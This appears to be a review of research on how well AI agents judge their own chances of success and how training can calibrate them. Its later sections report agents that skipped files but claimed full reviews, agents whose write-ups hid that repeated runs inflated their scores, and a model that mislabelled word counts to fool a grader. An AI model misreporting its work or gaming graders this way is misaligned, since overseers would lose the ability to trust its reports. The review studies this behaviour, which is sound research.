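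To correct its estimates, an agent has to know how far off they tend to be. If it underestimates its errors, which is most likely in unfamiliar work, it will correct too little. An agent can also be calibrated on average over all the plans it considers and still be overconfident about the ones it chooses. In multicalibration terms, the chosen plans have to be one of the groups on which the agent is calibrated. They are also usually the only plans whose results anyone sees.

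### Betting on coding tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether models can predict their success at coding. Every model was overconfident in all three experiments. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe models as of late 2025.

In one experiment, models saw 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one before trying. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most did better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones and better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

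In another experiment, models received a series of nine contracts, each for one Python task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. After each accepted contract, the model learned whether it had succeeded, and it could still see these results when considering later contracts. The prompt included a warning that some contracts were very hard and that past failures were a sign of overconfidence.

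Half the contracts were for tasks that the models could solve and half for tasks that they couldn't. Accepting everything or declining everything would therefore earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn $4.50 over nine contracts. If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

so a model that only wants to maximise its average profit should accept when p is above 50%. If it says 80%, it expects to earn 60 cents. If its real chance is 50%, it earns nothing on average.

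Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its results. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, which is the right proportion, and its profits rose. But its AUROC didn't improve and its stated confidence fell only a little, so it had become more selective without getting much better at forecasting. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although they failed at half the tasks.

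#### Good decisions from bad estimates

Barkan and colleagues concluded that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their stated confidence. For each model and each level of profit so far, the researchers looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. So the models' decisions largely followed their stated confidence, and the main problem was that this confidence was too high.

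They also worked out what each model's choices implied about how it valued money. At the threshold T, a model should be indifferent between accepting and declining. If u(w) is the value it places on a total profit of w dollars, then

T × u(w + 1) + (1 − T) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

With a threshold of 70%, for instance, losing the next dollar must matter 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much as gaining one. All the models were *risk averse*, meaning they gave extra weight to losses and accepted only when their stated chance of success was far enough above 50% to compensate.

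This second test adds less support for rationality than it seems to. The researchers checked that u increases with profit, as it should for anyone who prefers more money. But the equation can be rearranged to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − T)/T) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

and the factor (1 − T)/T is positive for any threshold between 0 and 100%. The value of money therefore always comes out as increasing. The real evidence for rationality is that the models kept to their thresholds.

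A model that states 70% confidence and declines may dislike losses, or it may act on a lower confidence than it states. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The difference matters for honesty, because in the second case the stated number isn't the model's real confidence. Barkan and colleagues favour the first, more charitable explanation, and stated confidence did predict the decisions well.

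#### More progress, more confidence

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each. After every tool call, the model estimated its chance of eventually solving the problem. According to the prompt, the accuracy of these estimates counted, not whether the model solved the problem.

In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, though the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination between successes and failures. Then their confidence slowly rose on the problems they would fail too, and their discrimination fell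 below its starting level. Asking them to reflect on the finished work restored some of that discrimination, but only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others.

### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used harder problems and somewhat newer models: GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They picked 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines of code across four files. Another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at different stages:

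- before the work, from the task description and the existing code
- a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, from the record so far
- after the work, from the finished patch.

These agents could read files and search the code, but couldn't run tests. In a variant of the final review, the prompt asked the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
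|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All nine sets of estimates had worse Brier scores than answering 50% every time would have. In the ordinary review after the work, the agents gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of success, so a developer who checked only the patches with low estimates would miss most of the failures.

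All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the later agent could see the patch. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. For one task in a web browser's code, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because it would have to know an exact setting name without being able to look it up. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

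This pattern is only suggestive, because the study is small. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC was 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it, so chance could explain the difference. Gemini 3 Pro solved only 22 tasks, which leaves little to compare. The overconfidence is much too large to result from the small sample. Some of it may reflect test requirements that the agents couldn't see, but a calibrated agent would allow for them.

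#### Losing confidence for no good reason

The agents' confidence estimates fell as they worked, a pattern Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its confidence fell on 97% of its tasks, and GPT-5.2-Codex's fell on 71%.

Average confidence fell about equally on successes and failures, so these doubts did little to identify failing tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, it fell slightly more on successes. Between the first and last of these estimates, the model's calibration error improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its average confidence had moved closer to the true success rate, but its estimates barely distinguished tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

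Such a steady decline would be a warning sign even if nobody knew the outcomes. A coherent forecaster, in Dawid's sense, can't expect its own confidence to fall, because if it did, it should already be less confident. Evidence may raise or lower individual forecasts, but over 100 tasks the changes should roughly cancel out. An average that goes from 58% to 17% shows that the early estimates, the late ones or both fail to reflect what the model could have known.

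Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in the Claude Sonnet models, which became more confident as they worked. In their experiment the working agent judged itself, whereas here a separate agent read the record. The models and tasks also differed. Whether confidence rises or falls probably depends on such details, so developers shouldn't assume that a fall midway means the agent is failing.

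#### Asking for bugs

For all three models, estimates made after the work were best calibrated when the reviewing agent was asked to find bugs, though this raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. One patch that failed had added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, found that a later function would drop the identifier, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

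But when most tasks fail, lower estimates look better even if they add no information. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the estimates dropped for successful and failed patches.

| Average fall in estimate | Successful patches | Failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

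For GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug-finding prompt simply lowered all the estimates. Recalibrating its original estimates with a fitted curve worked far better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 instead of 0.30. For the other two models, the prompt seems to have helped them tell which patches were wrong, though neither difference was statistically significant.

#### Agreement among models

Even when all three models agreed on whether they would succeed or fail, they were usually wrong. Before starting work, they made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. Their average estimates of success were 64% or more, so most of this agreement was presumably shared optimism. With the bug-finding prompt, the models agreed on only 44% of the tasks, but a larger share of those predictions, 38%, were correct.

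Kaddour and colleagues also checked whether models favour their own work. On a sample of 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, while Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches, so bias towards their own work can't explain the main result. These experiments don't rule out that the agents compute something more useful than the confidence they state, which is why *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) looks for signs of success in small coding agents' internal representations.

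### Searching the web and running code

Agents that search the web for an answer can be much better at recognising failure, at least once they have finished. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions that take many searches to answer. The agents stated their confidence at every step. Confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85, but halfway through, no measure of uncertainty exceeded 0.60.

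The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, averaging more than eight switches per question on one benchmark. One question asked for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent's confidence fell from 70% to 55% over its first four searches, although the fourth produced the lead it needed. Its confidence then rose to 85% when it opened a page about Francis L. Bartels, the right answer, and to 95% after it checked the details. The early figures reflected searches that the agent later gave up, so they were poor predictors of the task's outcome.

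The final estimates were still too high. Halfway through, the agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded on 31% of tasks, and by the end their confidence had fallen only to 65%. Even so, the final estimates would help a developer choose what to check. Flagging every task with a final confidence below 90% would catch 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged tasks would be failures. At the halfway point, the same rule would flag nearly every task. Restarting a task after a low final estimate also worked better than interrupting it whenever confidence dropped, and took about the same number of steps.

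These results are much better than those on SWE-bench Pro, probably in part because a web agent can compare its answer with each clue in the question, while a coding agent may not know every condition its patch has to meet. But results on coding tasks aren't always worse. On 89 command-line tasks, three of the models in *Last Step Matters* had final AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.87. Their AUROCs halfway through (0.66 to 0.78) were also higher than those of the same kind of agents when searching. Commands change files and have lasting effects, and agents switched plans less often, which may make early confidence more informative.

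#### Confidence in wrong answers

The kind of tool may affect confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B: one without tools, one with only instructions for using a tool, and one that had also been trained with the tool. The tool was either search, for factual questions, or writing and running code, for mathematics. The table shows each version's average confidence in its wrong answers, counting only questions that all three got wrong.

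| Questions | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (search) | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA (search) | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (code) | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 (code) | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 (code) | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Searching made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while running code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A search nearly always returns text that seems relevant, which the model may take as support for a wrong answer. A program can crash or print a result that contradicts the model's reasoning.

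That explanation is plausible, but the search tasks were factual questions and the code tasks were mathematics, so some of the difference may come from the subject rather than the tool. Confidence in wrong answers is also only part of calibration. On Natural Questions, search and training raised accuracy from 16% to 43%, so the overall gap between confidence and accuracy probably shrank even though the agent became more confident in its remaining errors. However, Xuan and colleagues cite search benchmarks on which agents with tools had larger calibration errors than models without them.

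This pilot study used one small model from 2024, and larger agents may respond differently. Even with code, the model's confidence in wrong answers never fell below 87%. Running code also tests only what the code covers, and the shop agent's code covered only the simulated server.

### Models released since mid-2026

Newer agents can complete much longer tasks, so the success rates above are out of date, and the size of the overconfidence may be too. But these agents still fail often enough for their forecasts to matter. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

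A small test from September 2026 gives some idea of how newer agents judge themselves. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked agents 41 financial questions, three times each. The agents had to find and combine facts from a folder that contained either just the relevant documents or many irrelevant ones too. The table gives overall averages for two of the six models, calculated from the published results for each confidence band.

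| Model | Documents | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Relevant only | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Full folder | 98% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Full folder | 88% | 81% |

These gaps are far smaller than those on SWE-bench Pro, but the tasks were much easier for the models. An agent that is right 83% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 17 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol came close to that limit. With only the relevant documents, it reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers, so its confidence was little help in finding the 21 wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidence levels. In the full folder, it was right 89% of the time when its confidence was 90% or more, and 65% when its confidence was between 80% and 89%.

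The test probably exaggerates the errors, because its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for using a different date format or abbreviation. Under the original grading, the six models gave 72% of their wrong answers in the full folder with at least 80% confidence. That share fell to about half after a provisional regrading, but confident errors remained under every version of the grading. Sánchez also found that the models tended to fail on the same questions, though the correlation between their results fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after the regrading.

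#### Reports that leave out known problems

An agent's report is sometimes more confident than its own record justifies. NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open some of the files. In about four out of five of these incomplete reviews, it didn't tell the user that it had skipped files, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such false claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file.

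An agent doesn't need a good model of the world to report correctly which files it opened. That list is in its own record, although it may not check it when it writes the report. Better calibration about whether code works wouldn't necessarily make the agent more accurate about what it has done.

Epoch AI found a clearer case in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a better way of training language models. The benchmark was a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after adjusting for running time, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement, but both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded.

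The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the ones that happened to score well. This is an example of the optimiser's curse, in which the best of several noisy results usually overstates how well the method works. Although a researcher could make this mistake sincerely, the transcripts show that both agents recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them.

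Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behaviour. Sincere overconfidence alone can't explain it, because the transcripts already contained the reason for doubt. A reader who had only the write-ups would have had to repeat the analysis to find that reason.

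## Can training make an agent's confidence more informative?

Training can make a model's stated confidence far more accurate on tasks like those it was trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, the model usually becomes less overconfident but only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual method is reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high reward. Ma and colleagues found that rewarding correctness alone can increase overconfidence, so the main remedy is to make the reward depend on the stated confidence too.

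### A reward for accuracy and calibration

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to reason about a question, answer it, discuss what might be wrong with the answer and then state a confidence q. With c = 1 for a right answer and c = 0 for a wrong one,

reward = c − (q − c)²

The first term rewards correctness and the second is the squared error from the Brier score.

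| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

A reward for correctness alone gives every wrong answer zero, however confident the model was. With a Brier penalty, which squares the gap between stated confidence and the outcome, a wrong answer given at 95% confidence is penalized about two and a half times as much as one given at 60%.

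If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected squared error is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as with any Brier score. The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model earns the most on average by reporting q = p, which gives it an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model should also give the answer that is most likely to be right. If the shop's coding agent can choose between a fix with a 60% chance of working and one with a 30% chance, reporting those chances honestly earns it an average of 0.36 for the first fix and 0.09 for the second.

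The same reward follows from the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, where t is the target. They counted the model as abstaining whenever its stated confidence was below t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, the reward equals c − (q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model can state a single confidence for use with every target.

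### When a wrong answer pays better

The correctness term is essential because, with the squared error alone, a model can score perfectly by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The penalty also has to be small enough not to outweigh the reward for correctness. When the stated confidence q is below 50%, a right answer has a larger squared error than a wrong one, by (1 − q)² − q² = 1 − 2q. This difference is never more than 1, so one point for correctness always makes up for it.

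Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no such limit. It penalises a right answer by −ln q, which grows without bound as q approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness is always enough. With log loss in place of the squared error, an honest report earns on average

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 50% the expected reward is −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. The model therefore gets more reward by trying to answer only if its chance of being right is above about 65%.

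Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether models really learn to do this. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, on questions about a set of passages, after removing some of the passages at random. The table shows the model's accuracy under different rewards.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
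|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus squared error, nothing for correctness | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the penalty for squared error makes answering worthwhile only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct. The model lost the largest share of its accuracy on the hard questions, where it sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. That answer is honest and well calibrated, but useless to someone who wanted an answer the model could have given.

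Log loss caused no such drop in accuracy at about a fifth of its normal weight, and Tan and colleagues suggest keeping the stated confidence slightly away from 0% and 100% to remove the remaining incentive. They also designed rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, which might suit a developer who prefers unnecessary flags to missed errors. One gives a wrong answer stated with 95% confidence a reward of about −2 instead of −0.9. It produced well-calibrated confidence on one mathematics dataset, but on another it cut accuracy on easy problems from 53% to 33%.

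### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one passage. They had removed one or both of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions, so uncertainty was often warranted. The table shows the model's results on HotpotQA and its average results on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

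| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets | None | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Other datasets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets | Calibration reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. The rise in AUROC matters more for flagging errors, because recalibrating the old confidence afterwards couldn't have produced it. But the model trained only on correctness already had a better signal in its token probabilities, which had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA. On familiar questions, the reward may mostly have taught the model to state something it could already compute. On the other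 datasets, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the token probabilities and 0.58 for a separate model trained to grade the answers.

The written discussion of what might be wrong helped a little. Without it, the trained model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other datasets. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same discussion lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

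Transfer was weaker when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead. On other subjects, the ECE was 0.25 with the calibration reward and 0.49 with a reward for correctness alone, but the AUROC was only 0.60. They acknowledge that calibration error often remains high in new domains, and that the model may give high confidence to answers that contradict each other.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the mathematics training on three models and got a similar result.

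| Model | ECE on other subjects, correctness only | With calibration reward | AUROC on other subjects, correctness only | With calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Qwen2.5-7B was right on 46% of these questions. If it had stated 66% every time, its ECE would also have been 0.20. Much of the improvement on unfamiliar subjects could therefore come from generally stating lower numbers, which wouldn't help a user choose which answers to check. Lee and Lee also added a penalty based on the model's confidence in its reasoning. This lowered the ECE to between 0.16 and 0.19 but hardly changed the AUROC.

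Transfer between similar kinds of work is better. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward on either mathematics or code. On mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.83 after training on mathematics and 0.82 after training on code. On code problems, it was 0.82 after training on code and 0.79 after training on mathematics. Calibration transferred less well to code, where the ECE was 0.08 after training on code and 0.23 after training on mathematics.

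### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* uses different targets to train the confidence a model states before reasoning and the one it states afterwards. The model makes several attempts at each problem. The reward compares the confidence stated before reasoning with the share of those attempts that succeed, and the confidence stated afterwards with the result of that particular attempt:

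reward = c + [1 − (before − success rate)²] + [1 − (after − c)²]

The format also matters. The first confidence was hard to train because its target is the same for every attempt at a problem. It collapsed to a handful of values unless the researchers first trained it alone for a while.

They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Without further training, they then tested the second confidence on graduate-level science questions (GPQA), ordinary trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). The table compares each model before and after the calibration training.

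| Model and test | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
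| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

These are some of the best results for transfer, especially for the larger model, whose AUROC is higher on trivia than on the mathematics it was trained on. The 7B model's results on GPQA show why it is risky to rely on calibration alone. Its ECE fell by more than three-quarters, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones than before.

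SimpleQA is a much harder test, and both models got about 95% of the answers wrong. Given its ECE of 0.30, the 7B model's average confidence was probably around 35%, while the 30B model's was probably around 45%. Stating 5% every time would have given a far better Brier score (0.05, against 0.16 and 0.21). But the models were trained on problems that they mostly solved, and they had no indication that their success rate had fallen so far.

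Matching each confidence to its own target seems to help with unfamiliar subjects. Swapping the two targets raised the ECE on all three question-answering datasets for both models. The researchers suggest that the first confidence reflects signs of difficulty in the question, such as its subject and format. Reasoning changed the 7B model's confidence only a little on those datasets. On average, the second confidence was five percentage points higher than the first when the answer was right and about four points lower when it was wrong. Most of the useful signal may therefore come from recognising hard questions rather than noticing a mistake in a particular answer.

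### Predicting the outcome of a whole task

The same distinction matters more for agents, because an agent may fail at a task it can usually do. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The main test was ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. The agent tried each training task six times, and the reward compared its confidence at every step with the outcome of that attempt.

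Four versions of this reward reduced the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, without lowering the agent's success rate of about 20%. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Stating 5.7% confidence at every step would have given an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054, while the trained agents had Brier scores between 0.044 and 0.054.

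The AUROC needs care too, because an agent's confidence can separate successes from failures for three different reasons:

- Difficulty. The agent is less confident on tasks that it usually fails.
- Position. The agent becomes less confident as an attempt goes on, and late steps mostly belong to failures.
- Foresight. The agent recognises that this attempt is going badly.

Confidence can look informative even when it depends only on the step number. Over all steps in ALFWorld, a rule that lowered confidence at each step did at least as well as every trained agent. The study therefore concentrated on the first three steps, where that rule does no better than chance, and made separate comparisons between tasks and between attempts at the same task.

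| Comparison over the first three steps | What it measures | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | Difficulty and foresight | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Different tasks, using average confidence | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Mostly foresight | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail. At the first step, before it had seen the result of any action, its AUROC rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. But it didn't get detectably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This comparison used only the 15 to 20 tasks with mixed results, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

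The training method may explain part of this. If all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step of that task. Only tasks with both successes and failures can teach the agent to tell the two apart. In TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games, the trained agent did get better at predicting early on which attempts at the same game would succeed. Its AUROC for these predictions rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole episode.

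Even knowing which tasks tend to fail is useful. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. A developer could use such an agent's confidence to decide which bugs to give it and which to give a person. But if the agent usually fixes a certain kind of bug, its confidence would be a poor guide to whether a particular fix of that kind had failed. The results also come from small models in simulated text environments, where the program itself determines whether the task succeeded.

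### What the reward can and cannot teach

A calibration reward can teach a model only about graded outcomes, and the model learns to predict the grade. Suppose 95% of the shop agent's fixes pass their tests but only 80% work in production. If training uses the tests as the grader, the agent earns the most reward by reporting 95% confidence on average, and its confidence gives no warning about the 15% of fixes that pass the tests but fail in production. Tan and colleagues note that grading mistakes can carry over into the trained confidence. The problem is worse when the grader and the agent share a false belief, because training then rewards the agent for being confident in it.

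This training can lower a model's confidence even in a firmly held false belief if the grades are accurate, but Yax and colleagues' results suggest that the effect may not carry over to other subjects. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for signals learned from models' internal representations. These signals transferred between datasets that needed similar reasoning, but not consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

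Trained confidence may not reflect what a particular model knows. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that different models agree on which factual questions are hard, and it found no signal specific to one model's knowledge after accounting for this agreement. A model can therefore score well by learning which questions models generally find hard. That would still help users, but it would miss errors unique to that model, such as those caused by learning a payment provider's rules from an outdated page. The paper leaves open whether calibration rewards can produce real self-knowledge.

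Rewarding stated doubt may also change what a model states without changing what it believes. Some change of this kind is welcome, because models often have a better signal than the one they report. Fan and colleagues looked at the probabilities an untrained model gave to the different confidence numbers it might state. Using the average of these numbers, instead of the one the model wrote, raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.644 to 0.765. They also found that models tend to reuse a few numbers for both right and wrong answers, even after training with a calibration reward. Their method avoids this by reading confidence from the relative probability of two special tokens, which can take any value between 0 and 1.

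Training helps less if the model learns to say "60%" about a certain kind of task but still acts as if it were sure. By the test of Evans and colleagues, that number wouldn't be its belief, and an agent that decides for itself when to check its work wouldn't check more often. Wu and colleagues found that it was harder to train a model to act on its confidence than to state it. When they put a confidence target in the prompt and rewarded the model for abstaining below it, the target barely affected how often the model abstained. They got much better results by having the model state a number and using a fixed rule to decide whether to abstain. Until someone shows that agents act on their trained confidence, it is safer to also apply a rule outside the agent, based on the number it states.

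### Training models to confess

Confession training rewards a model for reporting its own failures. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered a request as usual and was then asked to list the instructions it should have followed, say whether it had followed each one, and report any uncertainties. A separate model graded this confession for honesty alone, and admitting a failure never lowered the reward for the original answer.

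In one example, a model was asked to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, which could fool a weak grader, but then reported the failure in its confession. When the researchers deliberately used such a grader to train both the answers and the confessions, the model cheated more in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward, because a model that cheated can describe how it cheated and point to evidence that even a weak grader can check.

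This argument doesn't apply to errors the model hasn't noticed, since it can't confess to them. The tests were mainly designed to provoke behaviour such as cheating and breaking instructions, but the missed confessions still give some evidence about unrecognised errors. Averaged over the tests, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure counts all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the rate of missed confessions must be higher among cases where it broke an instruction. According to OpenAI, almost all the missed confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake.

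Confession training therefore suits reports that leave out something the agent knows, such as the write-ups in which two agents didn't properly disclose that they had repeated training runs to get a better score. It would do little for the shop's coding agent, which could truthfully confess that it had followed every instruction. The list of uncertainties might help if the agent mentioned that it had tested only against a simulated server, but the agent would have to recognise that this mattered, or someone would have to ask. Barak and colleagues write that a model's confession may honestly answer the questions people ask, but not those they "did not know to ask".

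### Will transfer improve with scale?

Some evidence suggests that confidence training on one subject carries over to others. Wu and colleagues call calibration a "transferable meta-skill" that doesn't depend on knowing the answers. They trained a four-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and tested it on SimpleQA, where it was right about 6% of the time. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and a smoothed version of the ECE fell from 0.82 to 0.46. The training helped on a very different subject, although an error of 0.46 is still large.

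Larger models may also benefit more. In *CALIBER*, discrimination improved more for the 30B model than for the 7B model on all three unfamiliar datasets, though the two models also differ in design. Fan and colleagues report that their method's advantage in calibration on mathematics grew as model size increased from 1.7B to 8B parameters. All of these models are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the results can't rule out much better transfer in those.

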